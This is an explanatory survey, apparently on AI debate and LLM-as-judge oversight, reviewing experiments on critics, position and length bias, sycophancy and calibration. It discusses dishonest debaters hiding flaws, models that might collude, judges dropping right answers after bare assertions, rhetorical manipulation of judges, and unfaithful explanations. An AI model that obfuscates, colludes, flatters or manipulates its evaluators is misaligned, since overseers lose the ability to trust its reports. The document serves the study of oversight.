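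In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) respond by changing the opponent's job. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true instead of having to name the false one. Alice must then pick a subclaim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question a human can answer. Alice earns a reward in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she has the direction right.

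Suppose an argument has ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither player can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw equally well at the next level, he is off by 0.01, and she earns almost nothing. Bob wins when neither player can find a flaw, so the protocol in effect places the burden of proof on Alice.

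The price is that some correct arguments lose too. Alice can be sure of winning with a true claim only if the argument for it is stable. If each subclaim's answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, then a ρ-stable argument satisfies

P(conclusion wrong) ≤ ρ × ε

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies found effective. The claim that most studies support the drug has ρ = 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. By the same calculation, an argument that needs all ten of its steps has ρ = 10. Many proofs and computer programs are fragile in this way, but Alice only has to find one stable argument for her case.

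They prove that an honest Alice with a stable argument d levels deep receives an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), and that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average reward below this without using vastly more computation than she does. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in their definition of stability. The guarantee does not yet provide a usable training method. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, the guaranteed average reward for honesty is only 1/4,096, while the reward from the last round alone can be as high as 1, so training would have to detect a very small difference in average reward despite much larger variation in individual rewards. Bob's computation also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each step.

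### Opposing advocates and biased deciders

Another difficulty is a judge who already believes the wrong answer. Irving and colleagues worry about this because a debate follows only one line of argument, which may use premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. In 1972, the psychologists Thibaut, Walker and their colleague Allan Lind studied a similar problem by testing whether opposing advocates could counteract a decider's bias. Damaska describes and criticises the experiment in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*.

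The case was a tavern brawl in which a man who had been attacked used force in return, and the question was whether this was lawful self-defence. The researchers wrote 50 factual statements, half favourable to the defendant and half unfavourable. College students acted as judges, and the researchers led half of them to expect that the defendant was guilty. In the adversary version, two students sat at tables marked "prosecution" and "defense" and each read out 25 statements. In the nonadversary version, one person read all 50.

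How the facts were presented made no significant difference among judges without an implanted expectation, but the biased judges convicted significantly more often after hearing one presenter than after hearing two. The gap was widest partway through, when they had heard only the facts against the defendant.

Damaska, a legal scholar trained in continental Europe, accepts the findings but denies that they show anything about how well a procedure finds the truth. The case had no correct answer, so the judges who followed their bias may have been right. The students also took every statement as true and never had to weigh evidence. The nonadversary version left out the defining feature of a continental judge, which is questioning the witnesses personally. The experiment can support only the narrower claim that hearing two speakers helps a biased decider resist their bias.

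He thinks each system distorts evidence in its own way. A judge who leads the questioning has to form an early theory of the case, and then tends to notice whatever fits it. A judge who listens to two parties can keep an open mind for longer, but neither party has a reason to mention facts that help neither side, and a skilled cross-examiner can make a reliable witness look doubtful. Debate has both of these problems, and an AI judge that can't ask questions has no way to get the facts the debaters leave out.

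### A critic for a weaker AI judge

Early experiments with language models gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had models argue about a story that only the debaters could read, and judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that this advantage shrank when judges could see the text, which suggests that debaters had helped partly by quoting it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) covered mathematics, coding and logic problems, where the judge could see everything it needed. They found smaller gains over consultancy, and no consistent gain over a judge answering alone.

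Elasky and colleagues tested the harder situation, in which the judge sees the whole problem and the whole answer. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test, all of which a computer can mark. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution and argues for it. A critic decides for itself whether to agree, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its own answer.

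They scored judges by macro-F1, the average of a judge's F1 scores on correct and incorrect answers. For each class, F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of items the judge rightly put in the class, FP the number it wrongly put there and FN the number it missed. If 70% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything is right 70% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.41, because its F1 on incorrect answers is zero.

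| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate | Correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
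| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairings that improved, the judges' false acceptance rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while false rejections stayed roughly level. Reducing false acceptances is more useful for training, because a false acceptance rewards the policy for a bad answer, whereas a false rejection only withholds a reward the policy had earned. Helpful critics typically supplied an input on which the program failed, or a part of the puzzle that the proposer's rule didn't fit.

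The size of the gain on code is less certain than it appears in the table. With a simpler judge prompt, the consultancy judges did better, and the first pairing's gain shrank to 7.3 points but remained significant. Elasky and colleagues also tried giving the code judges two independent consultants, which roughly matches the extra computation a critic uses. This didn't close the gap for the first pairing, so the benefit there came from criticism and not just from more text. They did not repeat this control on the logic puzzles.

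They propose two conditions for success. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the two pairings that failed, the critic was no better than the judge. These judges also checked much less once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise what each side had said. In all five pairings, the strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone wasn't enough for success.

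There were only five pairings, and the two conditions held or failed together in each, so it is impossible to say how much each condition matters. The evidence for the second is particularly thin, because even a diligent judge in the failed pairings would have gained little from a critic that knew no more than the judge did.

Rebuttals added nothing measurable. In 94% to 99% of cases in the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate. A developer who only wants a grade can stop after one criticism.

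However, the judges that benefited ended up within three points of the critic's own macro-F1, so a developer could have done about as well by using the critic's opinion as the grade. Developers would use a weaker judge because the stronger model may not be trustworthy, but nobody had trained this critic to win or to deceive. Elasky and colleagues show that a weak judge can use good advice from a stronger model, but they did not test whether it can reject bad advice.

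### People and AI models judging the same kind of debate

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) return to prior belief in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten unfamiliar scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement for three turns. In consultancy, one copy defended either the true or the false statement, and the judge could ask questions.

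The researchers recruited 507 people across five conditions and arranged for about half of each group to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Each person chose a statement, went through one procedure and chose again.

| Condition for human judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
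| Debate, in groups that would later discuss it | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the other changes were not. People in the consultancy condition became more confident without becoming more accurate.

Some of that rise may have little to do with the quality of the arguments. The percentages correspond to 38 and then 53 of 92 people. The group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so a debate that merely confused everyone into guessing again would have added almost nine points. The final score is about one and a half standard errors above 50%. The consultancy group had no such room to improve, and its final accuracy was 8.9 points lower than the debate group's, with a standard error of roughly 7.6 points. The study supports the view that people revise mistaken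 beliefs after a debate, but it gives much weaker evidence that debate beats consultancy.

AI judges responded in very different ways. Without any implanted belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Sonnet got significantly worse under consultancy. Other large commercial models barely changed, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%.

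The starting accuracy explains part of this contrast. Let a be the judge's accuracy beforehand, u the share of its wrong verdicts that the debate corrects and v the share of its right verdicts that the debate overturns. The change in accuracy is then

(1 − a) × u − a × v

A judge who starts at 41.3% accuracy gains from the debate if u > 0.7v, so it can gain even when the debate overturns right verdicts somewhat more readily than it corrects wrong ones. A judge who starts at 85% needs u > 5.7v. An opponent who is moderately good at correcting errors can therefore help a poorly informed judge and harm a well-informed one. Starting accuracy isn't the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 and Sonnet began at almost the same level and moved in opposite directions.

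Carro and colleagues also told AI judges to adopt a correct or a mistaken general belief. Debate made Sonnet's answers follow these beliefs more closely. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a correct belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a mistaken one. Thibaut, Walker and Lind saw the opposite in biased students. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved more like the students, and its accuracy with a mistaken belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The instructions may have confused some models, since the judge had to answer from its assigned viewpoint but also change its mind if the reasons were strong enough.

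### Voting and discussion after a debate

The researchers then tested whether several judges do better than one. For people, they grouped the individual answers and counted votes. Under majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were significant. Group discussion did not improve accuracy, as groups of people scored 63.0% before their discussion and 62.2% after it.

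People who judged a debate, including those in the discussion groups, were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 75.0% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only 27.6% of the judgments met that threshold. A developer could accept the verdicts that meet it and send the rest for further review.

None of the voting schemes significantly improved AI judges, and panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. When three copies of Sonnet had to reach a consensus through discussion, accuracy dropped from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority gave way in 53.8% of cases, compared with 5.1% for those in the majority.

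In three-judge panels of Sonnet copies that didn't need to reach a consensus, the pressure to conform also made lone judges more likely to abandon a correct belief (25.8% of the time) than a mistaken one (17.7%). In panels of different models, lone judges were more likely to abandon a mistaken belief, and discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges in these mixed panels also had different demographic personas, so the benefit may not come from using different models.

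### Letting the parties settle

In the debates that Carro and colleagues ran, neither side could concede. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of debate with a process closer to mediation, in which two models read each other's arguments, look for the crux of their disagreement, and decide after each turn whether to keep their answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weak judge then gives the final answer.

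The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two models had disagreed and exactly one was right. On average, judges were correct 62.1% of the time after disagreement resolution and 49.2% after debate. Guessing between the two answers would have scored 50%, so on average the debates didn't help the judges. On some of the hardest questions, judges scored well below 50% after debate, which means the wrong side was more persuasive.

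Disagreement resolution compares less well with other baselines. Judges who read two independent explanations, with no interaction, scored 57.0%. When GPT-4o was paired with Claude Sonnet 4, independent explanations beat disagreement resolution by 59.3% to 56.5%. Always taking the first answer of the better model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, more than any of the procedures, but a developer would need to know in advance which model was better. Stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

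When the two models agreed, the judge adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, whether or not it was right. The judge therefore contributed little, and the accuracy came almost entirely from the models correcting each other. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest. Dishonest models would have an obvious opportunity to collude, because the procedure rewards agreement.

### Assigned advocates and free critics

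Some graders copy the courtroom more literally. In *CourtEval* (2025), a grader scores a text, a critic acting as prosecutor attacks the score, a defender argues for it, and the grader then decides on a final score. The critic and the defender have their roles before anyone knows whether the first score is right.

People find it hard to keep such a role separate from their opinions. Spamann (2019), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, randomly assigned law students to one side of a legal argument and asked them to predict the result. Within 40 minutes they were overestimating their own side's chances, and reminding them that prediction requires neutrality made no difference. Language models may not share this weakness, but an assigned role deprives the judge of information even if it leaves the advocate's private opinion unchanged.

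Suppose 30% of answers are wrong, and a critic who is free to agree objects to 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. An objection then raises the probability that the answer is wrong to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or 77%. If the critic agrees with the answer, the probability falls to 9%. An assigned prosecutor always objects, so the objection alone leaves the probability at 30%. The judge can learn only from the objection's content, which is hard for a judge who was too weak to assess the answer in the first place.

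Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to choose their own positions, and even to agree, partly so that nobody would be rewarded for defending a lie. The later experiments mostly support them. AI judges gained most clearly from Elasky and colleagues' critic, which was free to agree. Debaters with assigned positions produced mixed results in Carro and colleagues' experiments and did not help Jiang and colleagues' weak judges. The three projects used different tasks and models, so the comparison is suggestive at best. A direct test that changes only the critic's freedom to agree would take few resources to run.

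A critic helps the judge when it can find errors the judge would miss and reduce them to something the judge can check, such as a failing input or a single false sum. It misleads the judge when the judge already knows more than the critic, when the judge counts an objection as evidence without testing it, or when neither party can locate the real flaw. Tests on questions with known answers can expose the first two problems. For hidden flaws, Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose rejecting the argument and accepting that some true claims will be rejected with it.

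## Speaking order, length and the right of reply

A judge can hear both sides and still favour one because of who spoke first, whose case was longer or who had the last word. None of these makes an answer better, so they shouldn't change the verdict.

### Judging in both orders

A developer can easily test for position bias by showing the judge the same two answers in the opposite order. The standard remedy is to do this for every pair and accept a verdict only if the same answer wins both times. If the verdicts conflict, the pair counts as a tie.

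Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs of answers in both orders and changes its verdict on 200 of them. This 20% flip rate is somewhat below the 25% to 50% that Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) cite from earlier research in *Reliability without Validity*. In 160 of the 200 pairs, the judge chooses whichever answer comes first, and in the other 40 it chooses whichever comes second. A developer who always put a new model's answer first would give that model the win in 160 of these 200 pairs. If the other 800 split evenly, the new model would win 56% of the time against an equally good rival. Judging in both orders removes this advantage.

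Calling the judge a second time with the answers swapped doesn't correct any of the 800 verdicts that stay the same. If 680 of them are right, the other 120 remain wrong because the judge makes those errors in either order, perhaps by choosing the longer answer wherever it appears. The 200 conflicting pairs have no verdict at all. Tossing a coin for them would bring the expected number of right verdicts to 780, but judging each pair once in random order would do equally well with half the calls. The second call is useful because it identifies the 200 verdicts that depend on order, which the developer can leave out of training or send to a better judge.

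Flip rate and position bias measure different things. Let f₁ be the share of pairs in which the judge picks the first answer both times, and f₂ the share in which it picks the second both times. Then

flip rate = f₁ + f₂

position bias = (f₁ − f₂) / 2

Position bias is the difference between the first answer's share of wins and one half, or 0.06 in the example. A judge can have almost no position bias even if its verdict often changes when the order is reversed. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the two sides in legal disputes, GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning changed its verdict in 57.8% of trials, yet it chose the first party 51.3% of the time. Mistral Small changed its verdict in 35.4% of trials and chose the first party only 35.3% of the time, so nearly all its changes favoured the second speaker. Across 20 judge set-ups, reversing the order changed between 11% and 58% of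 outcomes, and eight set-ups significantly favoured one position.

Some of these flips may be noise. Without any arguments, Magistral Small gave its most common answer only 71% of the time, so two runs on identical input could disagree in up to 2 × 0.71 × 0.29 = 41% of cases, which is more than its 37.9% flip rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger reasoning budget, the same calculation gives at most 6%, against a flip rate of 18.1%, so order probably does affect Sonnet. Running the judge twice in the same order takes little compute and would show how often its answer changes by chance.

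Researchers disagree about how serious position bias still is. Norman and colleagues measured it in 21 judges on MT-bench and found values from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found at most 0.04 in five judges and calls the bias negligible. Norman and colleagues also tested all five and measured 0.125 for one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The most likely reason is that Soumik used pairs of identical answers, which are obvious ties, whereas pairs of real answers include close calls.

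Position bias also depends on the task. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 order-dependent verdicts by Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of text summaries. Haiku chose the summary shown second in both orders in 794 of these cases, and the one shown first in both orders in only one. On MT-bench, its bias was only 0.041. A developer therefore has to measure position bias on the material the judge will grade. Order affects pointwise judges too, since *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) finds that the order of the items in a scoring rubric affects the score.

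Counting conflicts as ties can leave no coherent ranking, because a judge may tie answer A with B and B with C but prefer A to C. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead adds up the judge's probabilities from the two orders. If A gets 0.55 when it comes first and 0.30 when it comes second, and B gets the rest, B wins by 1.15 to 0.85. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the full method cut the rate of such contradictions from 15.2% to 4.4%. The paper also reports higher accuracy, but it counts a tie as an error whenever one answer was better, which helps any method that breaks ties. The method requires access to the judge's probabilities, which a developer may not have.

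### Simultaneous and sequential speeches

In a simultaneous round, each debater writes without seeing the other's statement. The judge still reads one statement first, but the developer can swap the order and ask the judge again.

In a sequential debate the second speaker answers the first, so swapping the texts would put a reply before the point it replies to. To balance the order, the developer has to run another debate with the speakers reversed, which takes far more computation than a second verdict. The debaters may also argue differently the second time, so a change of winner could result from the new arguments, the new order or both.

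Speaking first lets a party frame the dispute, but the second speaker knows what it has to answer. Simultaneous openings followed by simultaneous replies let both parties respond without giving either the last word. If rebuttals add as little as Elasky and colleagues found, a single simultaneous round may be enough, and it is the easiest format to balance.

### When the reply comes after the verdict

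A losing party may want to answer the judge directly. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether the way such an answer is presented matters. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions from five test sets and collected cases in which two models disagreed and one was right. In the conversational version, a user replied to a model's answer with the other model's reasoning. In the judging version, the model saw the question and both answers in one message and chose between them.

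| How the challenge arrives | Model adopts the challenger's answer | When its own answer was right | When its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side | 43.6% | 31.1% | 55.7% |
| Follow-up with full reasoning | 56.1% | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| Follow-up with only an answer, formally worded | 24.1% | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| Follow-up: "The answer should be C" | 84.5% | 75.7% | 92.9% |

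Seven of the eight models gave way more often in conversation than when judging side by side, although the overall difference was not significant for two of them. Llama-3.3-70B abandoned a right answer 80.3% of the time in conversation and 43.4% of the time as a judge. Only GPT-4o-mini gave way more often as a judge.

The bare assertion was the most effective challenge, even though it contains no reasoning. This is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. Casual wording may not explain the whole gap between the last two rows, because the formal message also included an instruction to consider the model's earlier analysis.

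All these challenges raised accuracy overall, but only because about half of the original answers were wrong. If a judge started at 85% accuracy, faced a challenge on every verdict and gave way at the same rates, its accuracy would drop to 67% with side-by-side judging and to 35% after bare assertions, according to the formula from the previous section, (1 − a) × u − a × v. Kim and Khashabi chose questions on which models disagree, so the rates would probably be lower on easier ones. Still, letting a losing party challenge every verdict is risky when the judge is usually right.

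Suttle and Lillis ran a similar comparison with legal disputes. A judge model first decided a case from the facts alone and then received an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed sides in 11% of cases when the argument came in a new prompt without its earlier decision, and in 55% when it came as a user's reply to that decision. GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning changed sides slightly less often when the argument came as a reply, in 11% of cases rather than 17%. Presenting an argument as a follow-up message can therefore make some judge models change their decisions too readily and others not readily enough.

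The developer should therefore put every reply into the record before the judge decides. If a reply comes later, the developer should start a new session in which the judge sees the case and both arguments side by side, with neutral labels and without its own earlier verdict. Kim and Khashabi give similar advice to users who want to correct a model. The developer should also run the new hearing in both speaking orders and give each party the same chance to respond.

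A developer can test the arrangement by submitting a reply that only asserts the opposite answer. An interested party's bare assertion gives the judge no reason to change its verdict, so any change beyond ordinary noise reveals a fault.

### Persuadable, but not unduly so

A judge who ignored every reply would pass that test. Suttle and Lillis argue that either party to a hearing must have some chance of persuading the judge, but that the judge must still reach an independent decision rather than repeat the better advocate's case. They set out to measure how far LLMs fall short of this standard.

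They took 15 appeals on which the human judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. The 20 judge set-ups then decided between arguments by different advocates. Since each advocate argued for either side at random, it should win about half its trials if the quality of argument makes no difference. For two advocates that win m₁ and m₂ of n trials against each other, persuadability is

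p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Across judges, the stronger advocate in a pair won 58% to 70% of the time on average, and 63% to 91% of the time in each judge's most lopsided pairing.

A low score can mean either that a judge has firm views or that it cannot tell a good argument from a bad one. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average score, but it also reversed its decision in 57.8% of trials when the order changed. Given only an argument against its initial decision, it switched sides 82% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro switched in 7% to 11% of such cases and had the lowest flip rate when the order changed. Gemini seems to decide from a stable assessment of the case, while GPT-5-nano tends to follow whatever it reads, so its decisions are close to random when it reads two opposing arguments.

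Suttle and Lillis treat how persuadable a judge should be as a political question, because it concerns how much a person should lose by having a weaker advocate, and they don't give a correct level. The developer of an AI judge has an easier task when the right answer is known, because a good reply should change a wrong verdict and a bad reply should not change a right one. The last two columns of the table above show these two cases separately.

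It is less clear what drives the judge models' decisions. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100. Like the judge models, both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate. The judge models consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. The judge models may be responding to something the graduates didn't value, but the graduates disagreed so often that their ratings are a weak standard of comparison.

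### Length and presentation

A word limit equalises speaking time but not the number of separate points each side makes. Even with a limit of 300 words, some of the judge models responded to that number. When the two sides made different numbers of points, Qwen3-8B with reasoning chose the side with more points 59% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only 43% to 45% of the time.

Evidence on verbosity bias conflicts in much the same way as evidence on position bias. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the verdict and the difference in length between two answers for all 21 judges. Soumik rewrote answers to be about 2.8 times longer, reasoning that an unbiased judge should call the two versions a tie. The bias score, which is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one, was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.04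 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.

In the larger study, Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared almost unbiased. A correlation across ordinary answers mixes length with quality, so it can miss a preference that shows up when the content stays the same. Soumik's test is better suited to detecting padding, though it used only 50 pairs.

A blanket penalty for length would be a poor remedy, since some answers are longer because they are more complete. When Soumik cut answers short, all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. Formatting had a larger effect than length. Four of the five judges strongly preferred text with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. Two people who judged 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for those four judges. A developer can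 remove this advantage by converting every answer to plain text before the judge reads it.

### Rhetoric in front of human judges

Presentation affects people as well. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues at Brown University (2026) tested whether rhetorical tricks can sway people who judge a debate. They had LLMs argue about who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, in six alternating turns.

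The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to use one of four manipulations: logical fallacies, technical jargon, verbosity, or anchoring, which tied later arguments to the facts that side had presented at the start. Each story had one plain debate and two versions of each manipulation for each side, for a total of 68 debates. Each of the 369 participants read one debate and named the culprit, earning a 50-cent bonus if they were right.

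| Manipulation | Shift toward the manipulated side | Significant alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 11.1 points | No (p = 0.052) |
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | No |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | No |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | No |
| All four pooled | 8.6 points | Yes (p = 0.002) |

The pooled shift is half the difference between the 66.9% of participants who sided with the first speaker when that speaker used the manipulation and the 49.7% who did when the opponent used it. Its 95% confidence interval is 2.9 to 14.2 points. Only about 75 people saw each manipulation, too few to establish a shift of this size for any one of them or to rank the four.

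Two features of the design affect what the 8.6 points mean. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six LLM judges toward the manipulated side and none away from it, so the manipulations were already known to work on at least one judge. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged when they rewrote the other side. The opponent could not object to a fallacy or point out that a long speech had little content. The experiment shows that these manipulations can sway LLM judges even when the transcript includes an opponent's speeches, but it doesn't test whether a right of reply would neutralise them.

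Asking people to watch for manipulation may not help much. About 55% of those who read a manipulated debate reported noticing bias, compared with 49% of those who read a plain one. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side were less likely to choose it (48%, compared with 63% of the others), but they were no better at finding the culprit. They may have discounted that side's case, which was as likely to be true as false.

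Participants were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as a large order effect, but each story always had the same speaking order, so the comparison is between two stories and two others. Among participants who explained their choice, accuracy ranged from 29% on one story to 72% on another, so differences in difficulty between the stories could account for the whole gap. Running every story in both orders would have separated the effect of order from that of difficulty.

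### Correcting the verdict afterwards

The remedies described so far change the hearing, whereas statistical correction adjusts the judge's confidence after it has decided. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) does this by multicalibration, which makes the judge's stated confidence match the actual frequencies within each of many overlapping groups of cases.

Let f(X) be the judge's confidence that people will prefer the first answer in comparison X, and let Y be 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. For a group g, such as comparisons in which the first answer is longer, the bias is

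bias(g) = max over I of | average of Y − f(X), for X in g with f(X) in I |

where I is a band of confidence, such as 0.5 to 0.6. Suppose the judge's average confidence in that band is 0.55, but people prefer the longer first answer only 45% of the time. CallM lowers the confidence by about 0.10, which takes it below one half and reverses the verdict. Where the judge says 0.80 and the true figure is 0.70, the confidence falls but the verdict stands.

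The developer doesn't have to name the groups. CallM turns each pair of answers into a list of numbers representing how they differ, and a learning algorithm uses these numbers to find patterns in the judge's errors. Across five datasets, this reduced the error associated with position by a median of 64% and the error associated with verbosity by 60%. Existing methods, which included averaging over both orders and adjusting for length, achieved reductions of at most 36% and 22%. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points.

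Most of those methods don't use human labels, so the comparison favours CallM, but it also beat methods that used the same labels to make a single overall correction. On a dataset of about 3,000 comparisons, averaging over both orders corrected position bias better than CallM did, until the researchers gave CallM information about which answer came first. Naming the groups also cut the remaining verbosity error by about 32% on average.

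| Remedy | What the developer must know about the bias in advance | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Judging in both orders | That order may matter, but not which position the judge favours | A second verdict for every pair |
| Word limits and plain text | That length or formatting may matter | Some useful content or structure |
| A new session for a late reply | That the judge may treat a follow-up differently | A new verdict for every reply |
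| CallM without named groups | No particular bias, but the errors must form a pattern in the numbers that represent the answers | A large set of human labels |
| CallM with named groups | Which features may matter, but not the size or direction of their effect | Human labels, plus a record of those features |

Developers can combine the two approaches. *DIAL* (2026) estimates the order effect separately from the judges' agreement with people, and uses a limited number of human comparisons to estimate that agreement. A developer with few human comparisons can use them on biases that swapping the order doesn't reveal.

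Removing a bias doesn't guarantee a good judge. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests a correction for length bias on reward models that grade school mathematics. Before the correction, a small model, DeBERTa, picked the correct answer 83.7% of the time when that answer was wordy and 49.5% when it was concise. Afterwards the figures were 46.6% and 45.8%. The bias had almost gone, but the model did worse than a coin toss on both kinds of answer. The same correction helped a larger reward model that had favoured concise answers. Its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 75.5% when the correct answer was wordy and didn't fall when it was concise.

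CallM's corrections are least reliable for rare groups, and they may stop working once a policy adopts a new writing style. They also depend on who supplied the labels. The Brown participants tended to favour whichever side used the manipulation, and a correction fitted to verdicts like theirs would teach the judge to do the same. Labels based on known answers avoid this, as does order swapping, which uses no labels.

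## Giving reasons

Having to write reasons may make a judge think harder before deciding. Other people can then use the reasons to check the verdict, and the losing party can use them to work out what to dispute. Many judicial decisions, however, come without detailed reasons, or without any (Katz and Zamir, 2025, *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving*).

### Before or after the verdict

When a language model acts as a judge, reasons it writes after the verdict cannot improve that verdict, because the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each depending on the text before it. Reasoning models work through a problem privately before they answer, so their verdict may rest on some reasoning even when it comes first in the visible answer. But they still write the visible explanation after the verdict, and it may not match the private reasoning.

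An explanation given after the verdict can still help a reviewer or a losing party, but usually only if it is faithful, meaning that it names what determined the verdict. If a judge prefers an answer for its length but calls it "more thorough", a reviewer who believes this will overlook the bias toward length. But an explanation that proves the verdict by itself, such as an input that crashes a program the judge called faulty, is useful however the judge reached its decision.

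Writing the reasons before the answer doesn't make them a faithful account of how a model reached it. Turpin and colleagues (2023), cited in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026), found that language models often rely on a hidden cue in the prompt and leave it out of the reasoning they write before answering.

### Experiments on human judges

In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Liu (2018) tested whether judges are less biased if they write their reasons first. An earlier version in Liu's doctoral thesis describes the main experiment, in which 145 serving judges from Zhejiang province, China, decided cases online during a 2016 training course.

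In the main case, three men rob a woman in her car and flee on a motorcycle. She chases them and hits the motorcycle, and one of them dies. The judges had to decide whether this was lawful self-defence or manslaughter. Half of them also read that the woman was a government official and that the stolen money was a bribe, for which she would face a separate trial. The bribe has no bearing on self-defence. Some judges decided directly, some wrote their reasons first, and some had to wait a minute before deciding.

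| Procedure | Average sentence, no bribe mentioned | Average sentence, bribe mentioned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide directly | 0.74 years | 2.04 years | 1.30 years |
| Write reasons first | 0.62 years | 0.96 years | 0.34 years |
| Wait one minute first | 0.65 years | 0.98 years | 0.33 years |

Writing reasons first cut the effect of the bribe by about three-quarters, but the statistical evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The effect was significant among judges who decided directly and not among those who wrote first, which doesn't establish that the two effects differ. The direct test of that difference was significant only at the 10% level, and the same test for the waiting group fell just short of that level. Each cell had only about two dozen judges. The bribe had no significant effect on conviction rates under any procedure.

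A second case tested whether writing reasons reduces the effect of every difference between defendants. A worker whose employer had withheld his pay stole cash from his colleagues, and half of the judges learned that he had recently left prison after an earlier theft. Chinese law treats this as a ground for a longer sentence, and it added about a year whether the judges decided directly or wrote reasons first. Writing reasons therefore seems to have weakened the influence of a fact the judges should have ignored, but not of one they should have used.

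Waiting a minute worked about as well as writing reasons, so the benefit may come from extra thought. Judges who decided the first case directly took 206 seconds on average, those who waited took 284, and those who wrote took 322. As with a critic, an AI judge that writes reasons should therefore be compared with one that uses the same amount of computation to reason privately. If the two are equally accurate, the reasons are worth writing only if somebody reads them.

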